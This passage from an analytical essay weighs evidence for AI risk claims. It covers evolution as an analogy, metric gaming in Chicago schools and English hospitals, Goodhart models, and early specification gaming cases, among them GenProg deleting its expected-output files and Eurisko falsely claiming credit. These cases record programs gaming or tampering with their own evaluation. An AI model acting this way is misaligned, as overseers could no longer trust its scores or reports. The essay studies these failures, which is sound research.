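The most important rival explanation is that human aims diverged because evolution could control so little. Selection changes genomes. A genome helps to build a brain and its learning rules, and the brain then learns from whatever it encounters. The human genome has about three billion letters, which could hold 750 megabytes at two bits each. A brain has roughly 86 billion neurons with perhaps a thousand connections each. Even if the entire genome were used to describe the brain, it would have only about one bit for every 14,000 connections.

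Barnett and colleagues compare evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a network. It is no surprise if the final network has quirks we wouldn't expect from the outermost objective, but these quirks are weak evidence about what happens when developers use gradient descent to adjust a network's connections directly. To match evolution's task, a developer would have to produce an AI with the right aims by choosing only its initial architecture and the settings of its learning algorithm, and no developer works this way.

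Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, applies the same idea to Soares's claim about sudden improvement. He assumes that a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one per generation. Almost all of this learning used to be lost when a person died. Once culture could preserve even one part in 10,000 of it, knowledge accumulated about 100,000 times faster than evolution could add it. Pope thinks this explains the sudden rise in human abilities, and that AI has no comparable untapped gain because developers already use most of their computing power to train the network itself. A commenter on his essay found this a plausible account of early culture, but asked why complex farming societies later made a second leap that put them far ahead of other human groups.

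Pope also denies that contraception shows a system behaving well in training and badly after release. He argues that each brain starts afresh and learns from the world around it, so ancient and modern people are the results of two separate training runs, not one system that learned in the ancestral environment and then moved to ours. This is a fair objection to treating a whole adult as something evolution trained. It is weaker when applied to a taste for sugar, which newborns already have, because selection fixed that taste in one environment and it now operates in another.

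Pope concludes that once we understand why evolution turned out as it did, and see that the reason doesn't apply to AI, we should stop mentioning evolution. He imagines a car company run by insane space clowns, whose cars explode because they have landmines for hubcaps. He argues that other manufacturers can learn nothing from these explosions. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out nearly every argument from past cases, because we can usually find some mechanism in a past case that AI doesn't share.

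Pope's rule is correct if the mechanism explains the whole outcome. Landmines would make any car explode, so the explosions are equally likely whether or not ordinary cars are dangerous, and the likelihood ratio is 1. The genome bottleneck explains only why selection couldn't write a precise aim into a brain. Human drives also diverged from fitness because selection could act only on circumstances that had arisen. Gradient descent has the same limitation, since it can adjust a network only on the examples it is given. Direct control over every connection doesn't help if two different aims produce the same score on all of those examples, and developers don't know which connections encode which aim.

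In an earlier essay, *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Pope adds that evolution could not have succeeded anyway. One reason to think so is that no brain could aim at inclusive fitness before anyone had the concept, whereas the human writing used to train an AI is full of ideas about human welfare. This gives AI developers an advantage but doesn't guarantee success, because even people who understand inclusive fitness don't care about it very much.

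*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a danger of closer control, in which a system's motivations come to fit its reward so well that it exploits the reward's mistakes. If the reward includes human approval, for instance, a capable system might kidnap people's families to force them to approve. In that case, removing the bottleneck makes goal divergence less likely but proxy failure more likely. Evolution is relevant only to goal divergence, so we can't use it to estimate how often proxy failure would happen.

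### Who discovered the explanation, and when

The learning-of-entailment solution applies only if someone already had the hypothesis in mind and then discovered that it explained human motives. No one in the history is an obvious candidate.

Tooby and Cosmides had explained by 1990 why organisms don't have fitness as their goal, but they had no hypothesis about AI for this to support. Yudkowsky's essay about taste buds doesn't mention AI. He was certainly thinking about AI, since his 2008 chapter on AI risk has a copyright date of 2007, but this doesn't show that he already held the tendency claim for goal divergence and then found that it explained a fact he hadn't used.

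Selection and gradient descent can each reward a disposition only for what it does in the circumstances that occur. A reader who knew the biology and how networks learn, but had never connected the two, could reasonably become more worried on noticing this shared mechanism. Learning only that human motives are an example of goal divergence would not be enough, because it gives them a name without identifying the mechanism.

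She would then also have to consider the bottleneck, which critics had set out clearly by 2023. It accounts for human motives without implying anything about gradient descent. Learning this should reverse at least part of the increase in her credence, as in the example where a competing hypothesis also explained the evidence. A reader who became worried in 2007 and never looked at the later objections still holds a credence that was reasonable only for someone who hadn't heard of them.

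### From one case to a frequency

The tendency claim concerns a frequency, and one case is weak evidence about a frequency, but it is some evidence. Suppose a person has no idea how often a certain process produces agents with seriously divergent aims, so she spreads her credence evenly over every frequency from 0 to 1. Her credence that divergence happens more than half the time is then 0.5. She examines one agent at random and finds serious divergence. Weighting each frequency by how likely it made this result raises her credence from 0.5 to 0.75, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 3.

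Human evolution would be evidence this strong only if evolution and AI training had the same frequency of divergence. Suppose she isn't sure that they do, and thinks that if they don't, the human case is no evidence about AI. Her result then depends on how likely she thinks it is that the two frequencies are the same.

| Credence that evolution and AI training share a frequency | Credence that divergence is usual in AI | Likelihood ratio |
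|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 1.22 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

These figures are also illustrative. The genome bottleneck is a strong reason to prefer the lower rows, but the limitation that selection and gradient descent share is a reason to stop short of the last one. A ratio between 1.2 and 1.7 seems defensible, and would raise a credence of 0.2 in the tendency claim to between 0.23 and 0.30. No plausible row comes close to supporting the 2025 book's phrase "vanishingly unlikely", so that claim needs other arguments.

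No animal species aims at inclusive fitness, but the millions of species count as a single case because the same process produced them all, with the same kind of genome and the same limits on what it can specify. Counting them separately is like tossing one coin a million times to learn whether coins are usually biased. The species show how often natural selection produces agents with other aims, which is apparently always, but not how often other processes do.

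Selective breeding differs from natural selection, but it also works through genomes, and it suggests a different conclusion. Breeders who wanted tame dogs chose the tamest animals in each generation and mostly got what they wanted. The bottleneck evidently doesn't prevent selection from instilling a disposition when breeders select for it directly. Anyone who argues from evolution has to say whether "be helpful to people" is more like tameness, which a breeder can see in a puppy, or more like inclusive fitness, which no animal can perceive.

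Human evolution has one advantage over an example picked from a long list, which is that it would have been an obvious comparison however it had turned out. If people had devoted their lives to spreading their genes, optimists about AI would surely have mentioned it. The likelihood ratio therefore needs a smaller discount than if a writer had searched through ten processes and reported only the one that suited her.

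### Learning within a lifetime

Critics of the comparison with evolution often prefer to compare AI training to what a person learns in one lifetime. Barnett and colleagues point out that human learning and gradient descent both change the network that produces the behaviour, and they say that "you do get what you train for." Their example is a culture in which everyone considers lending money at interest immoral, where a child will very probably grow up to agree.

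Pope adds that scientists can observe people learning and run experiments on them, but nobody can precisely measure the selection pressures on our ancestors. He concludes that we should rely more on human learning as evidence about how an agent's values relate to the criterion that shaped it.

The comparison needs an equivalent of the training criterion. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a theory by the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes that provides one. He divides the brain into a *learning subsystem*, which learns from experience much as a neural network does, and a *steering subsystem*, which is mostly hardwired and supplies goals, priorities and reward signals. The reward signals correspond to an AI's training criterion, and the adult's values to the AI's aims.

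On this comparison, people often don't pursue what their reward signals would favour. Many would refuse an operation that stimulated their pleasure centres for the rest of their lives, and some die for causes that bring them no pleasure. This is goal divergence, although it often produces values that we admire. Other people do pursue the signal itself, for instance by taking drugs that trigger it directly, which is closer to proxy failure. Human learning therefore includes successes and both kinds of failure, and the child who learns to disapprove of interest is only one example.

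That child, like other human children, was also born caring about approval, faces and company. Children would probably learn much less from their elders without these inborn drives, and a crocodile raised in the same village would not learn its morals at all. The reliability of moral upbringing is therefore evidence about learners with a human steering subsystem. Eight billion people provide plenty of such evidence, but nearly all of them share the same basic design, so they are weak evidence about a learner whose rewards an AI company wrote. Barnett and colleagues could reply that language models pick up human attitudes from human writing without any such inborn help. That may be true, but it is a claim about language models, and the way village children learn is not evidence for it.

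The two comparisons also overlap. A developer who trains an AI by reward has to write the reward signals, and in Byrnes's account evolution produced those signals for the brain. So if we compare the AI to a child, the developer is in evolution's position, and it matters again that evolution's reward signals led people to aims other than fitness. But the developer can watch the AI learn and change its rewards or examples when something goes wrong, whereas evolution, as Pope notes, never intervenes in a lifetime of learning. How much this helps depends on whether she can recognise a wrong aim while it still produces the right behaviour.

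## Institutions that game their metrics

Developers might still train an AI on a bad measure even if they could recognise every wrong aim. Most of the old evidence for this kind of proxy failure comes from schools, hospitals and governments that rewarded people for raising a number.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in a paper on British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it to control something. For example, even if prices have followed the amount of money in circulation for decades, banks and savers may change their habits once a government tries to hold down prices by limiting that amount. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, trace Goodhart's law to the failure of Britain's money-supply targets in the 1980s, but Goodhart stated it earlier.

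The social scientist Donald Campbell made a broader claim in the same decade. He argued that the more officials rely on a social indicator, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that Campbell arguably had the idea first.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it in 1997, though Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit the wording to Keith Hoskin, who published it a year earlier. Goodhart wrote of a tendency and Campbell of a pressure that grows the more a measure is used, but the popular wording makes a stronger claim, since it implies that any measure stops being a good one once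 it becomes a target. If that were true, it would take little further argument to show that proxies tend to fail.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms. The *regressional* effect occurs whenever a measure contains random error. Suppose job applicants' skill averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, an entrance test adds error with a standard deviation of 5, and both are normally distributed. Skill then has a variance of 100 and the error a variance of 25, so skill accounts for 100/125, or 80 percent, of the variance in scores. An applicant who scores 75 is 25 points above average, and her expected skill is 50 + 0.8 × 25 = 70. For an applicant who scores 90, it is 82. The gap between score and expected skill grows from 5 to 8 points, but the employer still does better by hiring the second applicant. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which gives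 the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, calls this the easiest effect to beat, because one can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how far to discount a high score.

The *extremal* effect occurs when optimization goes beyond the range in which people observed the relationship between the metric and the goal. A wind gauge may be accurate up to its design limit but read too low in a hurricane, so its readings stop matching the damage when the damage is worst. According to *Embedded Agency*, this effect is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply as optimization gets stronger.

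In the *causal* effect, acting on the measure breaks its connection with the goal. If an engineer uses past wind speeds to site many windmills, the windmills themselves may slow the wind. The *adversarial* effect requires a second agent with different goals, such as an employee who falsifies the figures that determine his bonus. Regressional, extremal and causal effects can all occur without a second agent, which matters when the optimiser is a machine.

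### Cheating in Chicago schools

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers and administrators who had cheated on their pupils' behalf. They had pupils' answers to every question on a standardized test that Chicago's public schools gave each year from 1993 to 2000. The data included more than 700,000 records, one per pupil per year.

Jacob and Levitt combined two signs of cheating. If a teacher alters answer sheets, her pupils' scores should jump and then stagnate or fall the next year, because the gains didn't come from learning. Her class may also produce suspicious answers, such as long blocks of answers that are identical across pupils, or correct answers to hard questions from pupils who missed the easy ones. Either sign can have an innocent cause. The two were nearly unrelated in most classrooms, but the share of classrooms with this score pattern rose steeply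 among those with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt used the excess over the share predicted from the other classrooms as their estimate of cheating.

This method estimated that cheating occurred in 3.4 to 5.6 percent of classrooms on at least one of four tests in a given year, depending on the cutoffs. The researchers treat 4 to 5 percent as a minimum. When they changed six answers for half the pupils in a class themselves, the method caught fewer than 60 percent of the altered classes. When they randomly assigned pupils to imaginary classrooms, it found no cheating.

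Test results became much more important in Chicago's schools after a change of leadership in 1996, particularly for low-achieving pupils. Cheating by teachers then rose sharply in low-achieving classrooms but not in the others, which is good evidence that the pressure caused it. In *Catching Cheating Teachers*, Jacob and Levitt report that the schools let them check their detection method by retesting over 100 classrooms in spring 2002. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms suspected of cheating, while classes with large gains and no suspicious signs kept those gains.

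Some large gains were therefore real. Jacob and Levitt also cite several earlier studies suggesting that rewarding and punishing schools for their results may raise achievement, although others found that schools neglected untested subjects or moved more pupils into special education.

### Targets in English hospitals

From 2001 to 2005 the English health service published annual ratings of its trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, ambulances and other services. Each trust received between zero and three stars (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*). The ratings drew on about 50 kinds of target, and managers could lose their jobs over a poor rating. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, so they provide a comparison.

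Waiting times fell in England. In March 2003 almost no patients there had waited more than 12 months for a planned admission, compared with 10 percent in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland. The share of patients who spent over four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004, even though more people were using them.

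Some of the improvement was gaming. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and investigators found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. In such cases, the recorded times spiked at eight minutes, with very few just above it. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside the emergency department until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

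Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96 percent of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients in an independent survey said they had. The survey figure had still risen from 69 percent two years earlier. Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knows how much of the overall improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data. However, Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE account of Bevan's work there, has no doubt that the system reduced waiting times.

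Gaming occurred in an estimated one in twenty or so Chicago classrooms, and in the studies that Bevan and Hood cite, between 7 and 33 percent of organisations gamed a target. Both figures miss undetected cases. On the other hand, researchers have less reason to write about a target that did no harm, so published cases probably make gaming look more common than it is. The record supports the claim that strong pressure on a measure regularly produces some gaming, occasionally with terrible results, but not the claim that a target usually makes the intended outcome worse.

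### Cobras and nails

The most popular example of a gamed metric is much less reliable. British officials in Delhi supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it, and when the officials stopped paying, the breeders released their snakes. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) calls the story apocryphal.

Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* uses newspapers and government records to trace the rumour that people bred snakes to collect a government reward. In 1872 the authorities in Madras began to pay two annas for every venomous snake. People brought in 74 in March 1872 and 425,057 in March 1873. Alarmed by the cost, the government halved the reward and limited it to cobras. A newspaper reported an allegation that people were breeding them, but added that there seemed to be no limit to the number they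 could catch in the wild. In 1887 naturalists in Bombay called breeding for the reward "highly improbable", and suggested that the rumour arose because people collected wild eggs and kept them until they hatched.

The Society found no contemporary record of a breeding operation and no prosecution. It campaigns for snakes and considers the story an insult to Indians, so it has reasons to want it to be false. The lack of records also doesn't prove that nobody bred cobras. But there is very little evidence for the usual version.

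A Soviet nail factory supposedly made tiny, useless nails when planners set a target for the number of nails, and a few enormous ones when they switched to weight. People who tell this story usually don't name the factory, but economists have documented other gaming in Soviet industry. Planners based each year's target on the previous year's output, so managers took care not to exceed their targets by much. Bevan and Hood cite the economist Alec Nove, who wrote that a wise director would fulfil 105 percent of the plan but never 125 percent.

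A doubtful anecdote is weak evidence because people may tell it whether or not it happened. Let G again be the statement that strong pressure on a measure usually pulls it away from its purpose. Suppose the probability that people bred cobras is 0.5 if G is true and 0.2 if G is false. A confirmed case of breeding would then have a likelihood ratio of 2.5. But suppose the story had a 0.9 chance of becoming popular if it was true and, because it is a good story, a 0.6 chance even if it was false. The probability of hearing it is then 0.75 if G is true and 0.66 if G is false, so the ratio is only about 1.14.

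Someone who became convinced that nobody bred cobras would have to count Madras as evidence against G. The government there paid for more than a million snakes, and if this didn't lead to breeding, strong pressure failed to produce the expected gaming. With the same numbers, the ratio is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63.

### Someone who has never seen a target

The counterfactual solution is easier to apply to gamed metrics than to human evolution, because many people have never heard of star ratings. We can ask what an economist who understands incentives, but hasn't seen the results of any real scheme, would expect from one.

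Teachers and hospital managers want to keep their jobs, so one would expect some of them to raise the number they are judged by in whatever way is easiest. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom derived a similar conclusion in 1991 from a model of how people respond to incentives that leave out part of the job. Officials in Bombay made much the same prediction in 1877, when they wrote that there could be "little doubt" that higher rewards would encourage snake breeding, although they cited no case of it.

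The main rival explanation of the record is that people game metrics because they already had interests of their own. On this explanation, we would expect them to do it whatever trained machines turn out to be like, so the likelihood ratio would be 1.

However, people's interests explain only why they exploited a gap between the measure and its purpose, not why the gap existed. The English government used dozens of targets and still left out follow-up appointments for eye patients. Jacob and Levitt remark that it may be impossible to anticipate the many ways of gaming an incentive scheme. Whoever writes the measure faces this difficulty, and an AI developer may face it too, even if her system has no interests.

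To estimate the support, let W be the statement that the measures people write for complicated purposes usually leave serious gaps. Let E be the fact that gaps of this kind turned up in schools and hospitals, and let H be the tendency claim for proxy failure. Suppose E has a probability of 0.9 if W is true and 0.3 if it is false. If W has a probability of 0.9 given H and 0.5 given not-H, then

P(E|H) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84

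P(E|not-H) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60

The ratio is 1.4, which would raise a credence of 0.2 to about 0.26. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the economist has set aside every case of a badly written measure. If she still remembers other cases, the ratio will be closer to 1, as it was for the schools example. A sceptic can reply that developers can test and revise a measure many times before they release a system, while a ministry mostly finds the gaps afterwards. That difference would make W less relevant to AI and lower the ratio again.

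For goal divergence, the same facts give a ratio of almost exactly 1, because the teachers already wanted job security before the testing began.

A possible exception comes from Julian Le Grand's argument, discussed by Bevan and Hood, that targets can turn "knights" into "knaves" by rewarding managers who produce the right numbers even if they neglect everything else. Bevan and Hood add that honest managers may learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and begin to game the system. If the managers' aims changed, this would be a case of rewards altering what an agent wants. But the managers may have kept the same aims and changed only their tactics, and neither Bevan and Hood's figures nor Chicago's can show which happened.

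### What the mathematics adds

Under the learning-of-entailment solution to the problem of old evidence, an economist who notices that an AI's training objective is also a target should still suspect that people's interests explain the whole record of gamed metrics. Mathematical models of proxies are more informative because they contain no people whose interests could explain the results.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, suppose that every option has a true value G and a measured value M, where

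M = G + ξ

and ξ is the error. (G is now a quantity, not the statement about pressure on measures.) Someone keeps only the options with the highest M. The question is what happens to G as she becomes more selective.

The answer depends on the *tails* of the two distributions, or how quickly extreme values become rare in each. Heights have a thin tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult, while incomes have a heavy tail, since some people earn thousands of times the average. Suppose G is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. If the error has an exponential distribution, whose tail is fairly thin, the expected G rises as she becomes more selective and then levels off. If the error has a heavier tail that follows a power law, the expected G rises at first but then falls back to the average for an option chosen at random, because nearly all the highest scores belong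 to options with enormous errors, whose true value could be anything. But if G also has a power-law tail, heavier than the error's, the measure remains excellent however selective she is.

When errors are heavy-tailed, selecting more strictly on a measure can become counterproductive surprisingly early. As a rough guide, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least the top 49 percent of options if the measure (M) and the goal (G) have a correlation of 0.9, and at least the top 14 percent even if the correlation is 0.99.

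Most of their results assume that the error is independent of the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop this assumption and define four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens as the measure rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | The goal approaches its maximum, and the measure stays informative about it |
| Benign | The goal approaches its maximum, but among the top options the measure becomes uninformative |
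| Weak | The expected goal stays below some limit short of its maximum |
| Strong | The expected goal falls towards its minimum |

If the goal and the error both follow a normal distribution, and the goal varies more than the error, the effect is benign. Measuring both from their averages, the expected goal among options with M above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

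where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is positive if they tend to be high together. For the job applicants, a was 100, b was 25 and c was 0, so the fraction is 0.8, as before. If c were 25, it would fall to about 0.71, because more of each high score would be error. The employer would still gain by choosing higher scores.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct a case of the strong effect, in which the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where the true value is smallest. This could happen if the worst hospital departments had the most scope for misreporting. In one version of their model, doubling a high threshold divides the expected true value by four. They also show that the expected true value can fall without limit for some forms of dependence between the error and the true value.

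If these results had shown every kind of error to be benign, they would have been a reason to worry less. Someone who held the possibility claim for proxy failure, but was unsure whether such failure required an agent with interests of its own, can therefore reasonably become more confident on learning that it doesn't. The tendency claim gains less support, because it depends on which tails real measures have. Majka and El-Mhamdi say that this still needs empirical study.

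The models also explain less of the human record than they seem to. When a teacher alters answer sheets, her own interests explain her behaviour better than selection on random error does, and the economist knew about those interests from the start. So the mathematics supports the AI claim mostly independently of the evidence that schools game tests.

### When the record carries over to machines

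A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows that a metric can fail badly even when no one is trying to game it. A simple program recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever he has already seen. The designers' measure of his satisfaction is correct except that it underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 random settings of the program, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with his true satisfaction. The setting that did best on the measure scored 61,099 on it but had a true score of 986, while the best setting for the user had a true score of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple example as compelling evidence about real systems.

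The human record is a guide to such an optimiser only if the optimiser can reach a gap between the measure and the goal. A hospital could count a trolley as a bed by moving it into a hallway, but a program that can only choose the order in which patients see a doctor cannot do this. The search must also be strong enough to find the gap. Early success can therefore be misleading, because a weak optimiser may stay within the range where the measure works. Finally, the errors at the extremes must be large enough to outweigh the real gains, and people must fail to notice and correct the measure in time.

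Correction may work differently for machines. Bevan and Hood recommend better audits and some randomness in monitoring, partly because managers find it harder to game the system when they don't know exactly how an inspector will judge them. An optimiser without interests doesn't fear being caught, so an audit would help only by showing the developer what to fix.

The cases of deliberate deception are the least applicable to AI. Whoever "corrected" an ambulance's response time knew who would read it and why it mattered. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged the language models in its experiments too weak for adversarial strategies of this kind, but warned that later systems might be capable of them. A capable system would also need an aim that the deception served, such as getting a high score, and the institutional cases provide almost no evidence about which aims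 training produces.

In another respect, the human record may be too reassuring. St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to bad results in its own heart and lung transplant programme, and suspended the work before the government withdrew its status as a transplant centre. Most teachers in Chicago apparently did not alter their pupils' answer sheets, although many could have gained by doing so. Some were probably afraid of being caught, but others must have cared about their pupils or about honesty. These are also prior interests, and they made gaming less common than the incentives alone would have. An optimiser with no interests of its own also lacks these restraints, unless its makers find a way to build them in.

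## Early reports of specification gaming

When a program that searches for high scores games its objective, the case is closer to AI than any example of people gaming metrics in a school or hospital. Those people may have been protecting their jobs, a motive that programs lack. The oldest well-known cases involving programs date from the early 1980s.

### Five cases

Eurisko was a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that looked for useful rules of thumb and revised its own. Lenat entered it in a war game called Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet. Eurisko won two years in a row with fleets that exploited loopholes in the game's rules, for instance by spending the credits on a very large number of stationary, defenceless ships. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a table compiled by Victoria Krakovna of the AI company DeepMind,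 dates the case to 1983.

Eurisko's fleets won, as Lenat wanted. They went against only the intentions of the people who wrote the rules, so the win is specification gaming only if those intentions count. In a clearer case, Eurisko gave its rules credit for the valuable items they created, and one rule collected credit by falsely entering its own name as the author. Omohundro used this second example in 2008.

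In 1994 Karl Sims tried to breed simulated creatures that could move across land. He used *digital evolution*, in which a computer scores many designs on a *fitness function*, makes imperfect copies of the best ones, and repeats the process. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that his fitness function was a creature's average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like movements, but the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, which moved them fast enough to score well. Some added a somersault to keep going. Sims then let each creature settle before measuring its movement.

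*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a program trained to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. It used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. The program earned reward for getting nearer to the goal but lost none for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. Suppose it earns one point for each metre gained and the goal is 1,000 metres away. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. Riding in a circle 40 metres across earns about 40 points on the half of each lap that approaches the goal and loses none on the other half. After 25 laps, the program has earned about as much as it would from the direct ride, and further laps earn more.

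GenProg repairs faulty software by digital evolution, keeping the versions that pass the most tests. In one experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs had perfect scores although they were still broken. One of them had deleted the text files, and without them the fitness function gave every program a perfect score. Krakovna's table dates this case to a 2013 conference talk, Weimer's *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. Lehman and colleagues trace it to a 2010 paper, *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* by Schulte, Forrest and Weimer.

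The last case is a boat race that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of OpenAI described in 2016. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the program was supposed to finish a race in the computer game Coast Runners as quickly as possible, but it also earned reward for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to circle, hitting the same blocks again and again.

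### Which arguments came first

Krakovna's table gives the original source of each case, so readers can work out which cases people could have known about when they made a given argument. A stored copy, whose newest entry is from 2021, has 62 entries. The only undated entry is a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on its back. The other 61 divide as follows.

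| Argument | Entries from earlier years | Entries from the same year or later |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) | 14 | 47 |
| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014) | 22 | 39 |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) | 26 | 35 |

Eurisko, the falling creatures and the bicycle were old evidence for all three arguments. GenProg's deleted files were old evidence for the second and third, whichever date is right.

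These counts depend on when someone published each case, which may be long after it happened. The table gives 2018 for a noughts-and-crosses program that won by playing moves so distant that its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the board and crashed. Lehman and colleagues say this happened in a university class in 1997. They also say most such stories had spread only by word of mouth, so a researcher in the field may have known some of them for twenty years before they appeared in print.

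The 14 entries from before 2008 come from only 11 projects, because Sims's creatures account for three of them and Eurisko for two. Two creatures from the same simulator are not independent evidence about how often designers make mistakes.

The boat race was new evidence for the arguments of 2008 and 2014, so Glymour's problem of old evidence didn't arise. But at least 22 cases had already been published by 2014, so it was safe to predict that some program would game its reward in the following years. The boat race also came to public notice through Amodei, first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, who had an interest in such failures, so it may have been as selected as an old case.

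### The missing denominator

Krakovna announced her list in a 2018 post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*. She explained that the term refers to behaviours that are "clearly hacks" rather than just poor solutions. She merged several existing lists and used a form to collect more cases from readers, who had no reason to send in programs that did what their designers wanted.

Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on digital evolution mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Only some of the 32 are specification gaming. Others are legitimate solutions that were better than anyone expected, such as a six-legged robot that walked on its elbows when the task was to move without its feet touching the ground. Krakovna credits Lehman and colleagues for 14 of the 62 entries in her table, and at least three more entries appear in both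 collections, so a writer who cites the two as separate evidence counts many cases twice.

Neither collection has a *denominator*, the number of runs its cases came from. If 70 cases came from 1,000 runs, programs gamed their objectives in 7 percent of runs, but if they came from 1,000,000, the rate was 0.007 percent.

Suppose researchers have made a million runs. If gaming happens in one run in 10, there are about 100,000 cases to find, and if it happens in one in 10,000, there are about 100. A collector could list 70 cases either way, by finding fewer than one in a thousand of them at the higher rate or 70 percent at the lower rate. If the chance that such a list exists is 0.99 at the higher rate and 0.90 at the lower rate, the list favors the higher rate by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1.

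A much smaller record would be more informative if someone chose the runs in advance. Suppose a researcher picks 20 runs at random and examines every one. If gaming happens in one run in 10, she has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one case. If it happens in one in 10,000, her chance is 0.2 percent. Finding any would therefore favour the common rate by about 440 to 1, and finding none would favour the rare rate by about 8 to 1.

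Counting runs can still mislead, because a thousand runs of one badly scored project may all find the same loophole. A random sample of projects would be better. Researchers could record whether anything gamed the designers' first objective in each project, how long the designers took to notice, and how many corrections they needed. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often evolution surprises them, which would be a step in this direction.

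Reports can also make gaming look rarer than it is. Scientific papers usually describe only the final, successful experiments, so they may never mention a loophole that a designer found and closed. Lehman and colleagues say that experienced researchers in digital evolution all know about the phenomenon, although the academic literature hardly mentions it, and they conclude that surprise is "common, rather than a rare exception". The researchers' impression is better evidence of frequency than the 32 stories, because someone who has watched hundreds of experiments has some sense of how many went as planned. But these researchers answered a call for surprising stories, so they may not be typical.

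Research on automated program repair comes closer to showing how often gaming occurs, because the number of attempted repairs is known. Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues report in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* that GenProg fixed 55 of 105 bugs. However, GenProg treats a bug as fixed when the program passes its tests, so some of these repairs might have been gaming. Researchers later checked patches from GenProg and three similar tools against formal specifications. In the cases they studied, the tools were more likely to accept a spurious repair than to produce a real one. A spurious repair that passes the tests fits the definition of specification gaming, even if it isn't interesting enough to retell. Gaming may therefore be common in this field, where the tests are known to be weak, but we can infer little from this about the rate elsewhere.

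### What a programmer of 1980 would have expected

A programmer in 1980 is a good person to imagine for the counterfactual solution, because she understands computers but has never heard of Eurisko or Sims. She knows that a computer follows its instructions even when they are mistaken, and she has probably written a program that passed her tests but was still wrong.

The falling creatures and the circling bicycle could not have happened if the possibility claim about proxy failure were false. Anyone who believed these reports therefore had conclusive evidence for the claim by 1998, and the dozens of later cases added almost no further support.

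The early reports give much less support to the tendency claim. A programmer in 1980 would have expected that if thousands of researchers wrote objectives by hand and let computers search for high scores, some of the objectives would have loopholes. She would have expected this whether or not capable AI systems will usually fail in serious ways. She might not have predicted any particular story, but each one is about equally improbable under either hypothesis, so its strangeness doesn't affect the likelihood ratio.

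Lehman and colleagues rightly warn that hindsight makes these results look more predictable than they were. It is more informative that designers sometimes closed one loophole and then met another. Peter Krcah first scored simulated creatures by the greatest height of their centre of gravity, hoping they would jump, but some just had tall, static bodies. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground, and some scores improved nearly tenfold. The creatures with these scores were long poles with heavy heads, which fell over and swung their feet into the air.

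William Punch worked with physicists to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Their search put every atom at the same point in space. After the physicists corrected their energy model, a second search found an arrangement that violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how one states it. In the table below, H is the tendency claim for proxy failure. The probabilities are invented, but they take into account that people collected these stories because they were striking.

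| What the evidence is | P(E\|H) | P(E\|not-H) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one program gamed its objective | 0.999 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
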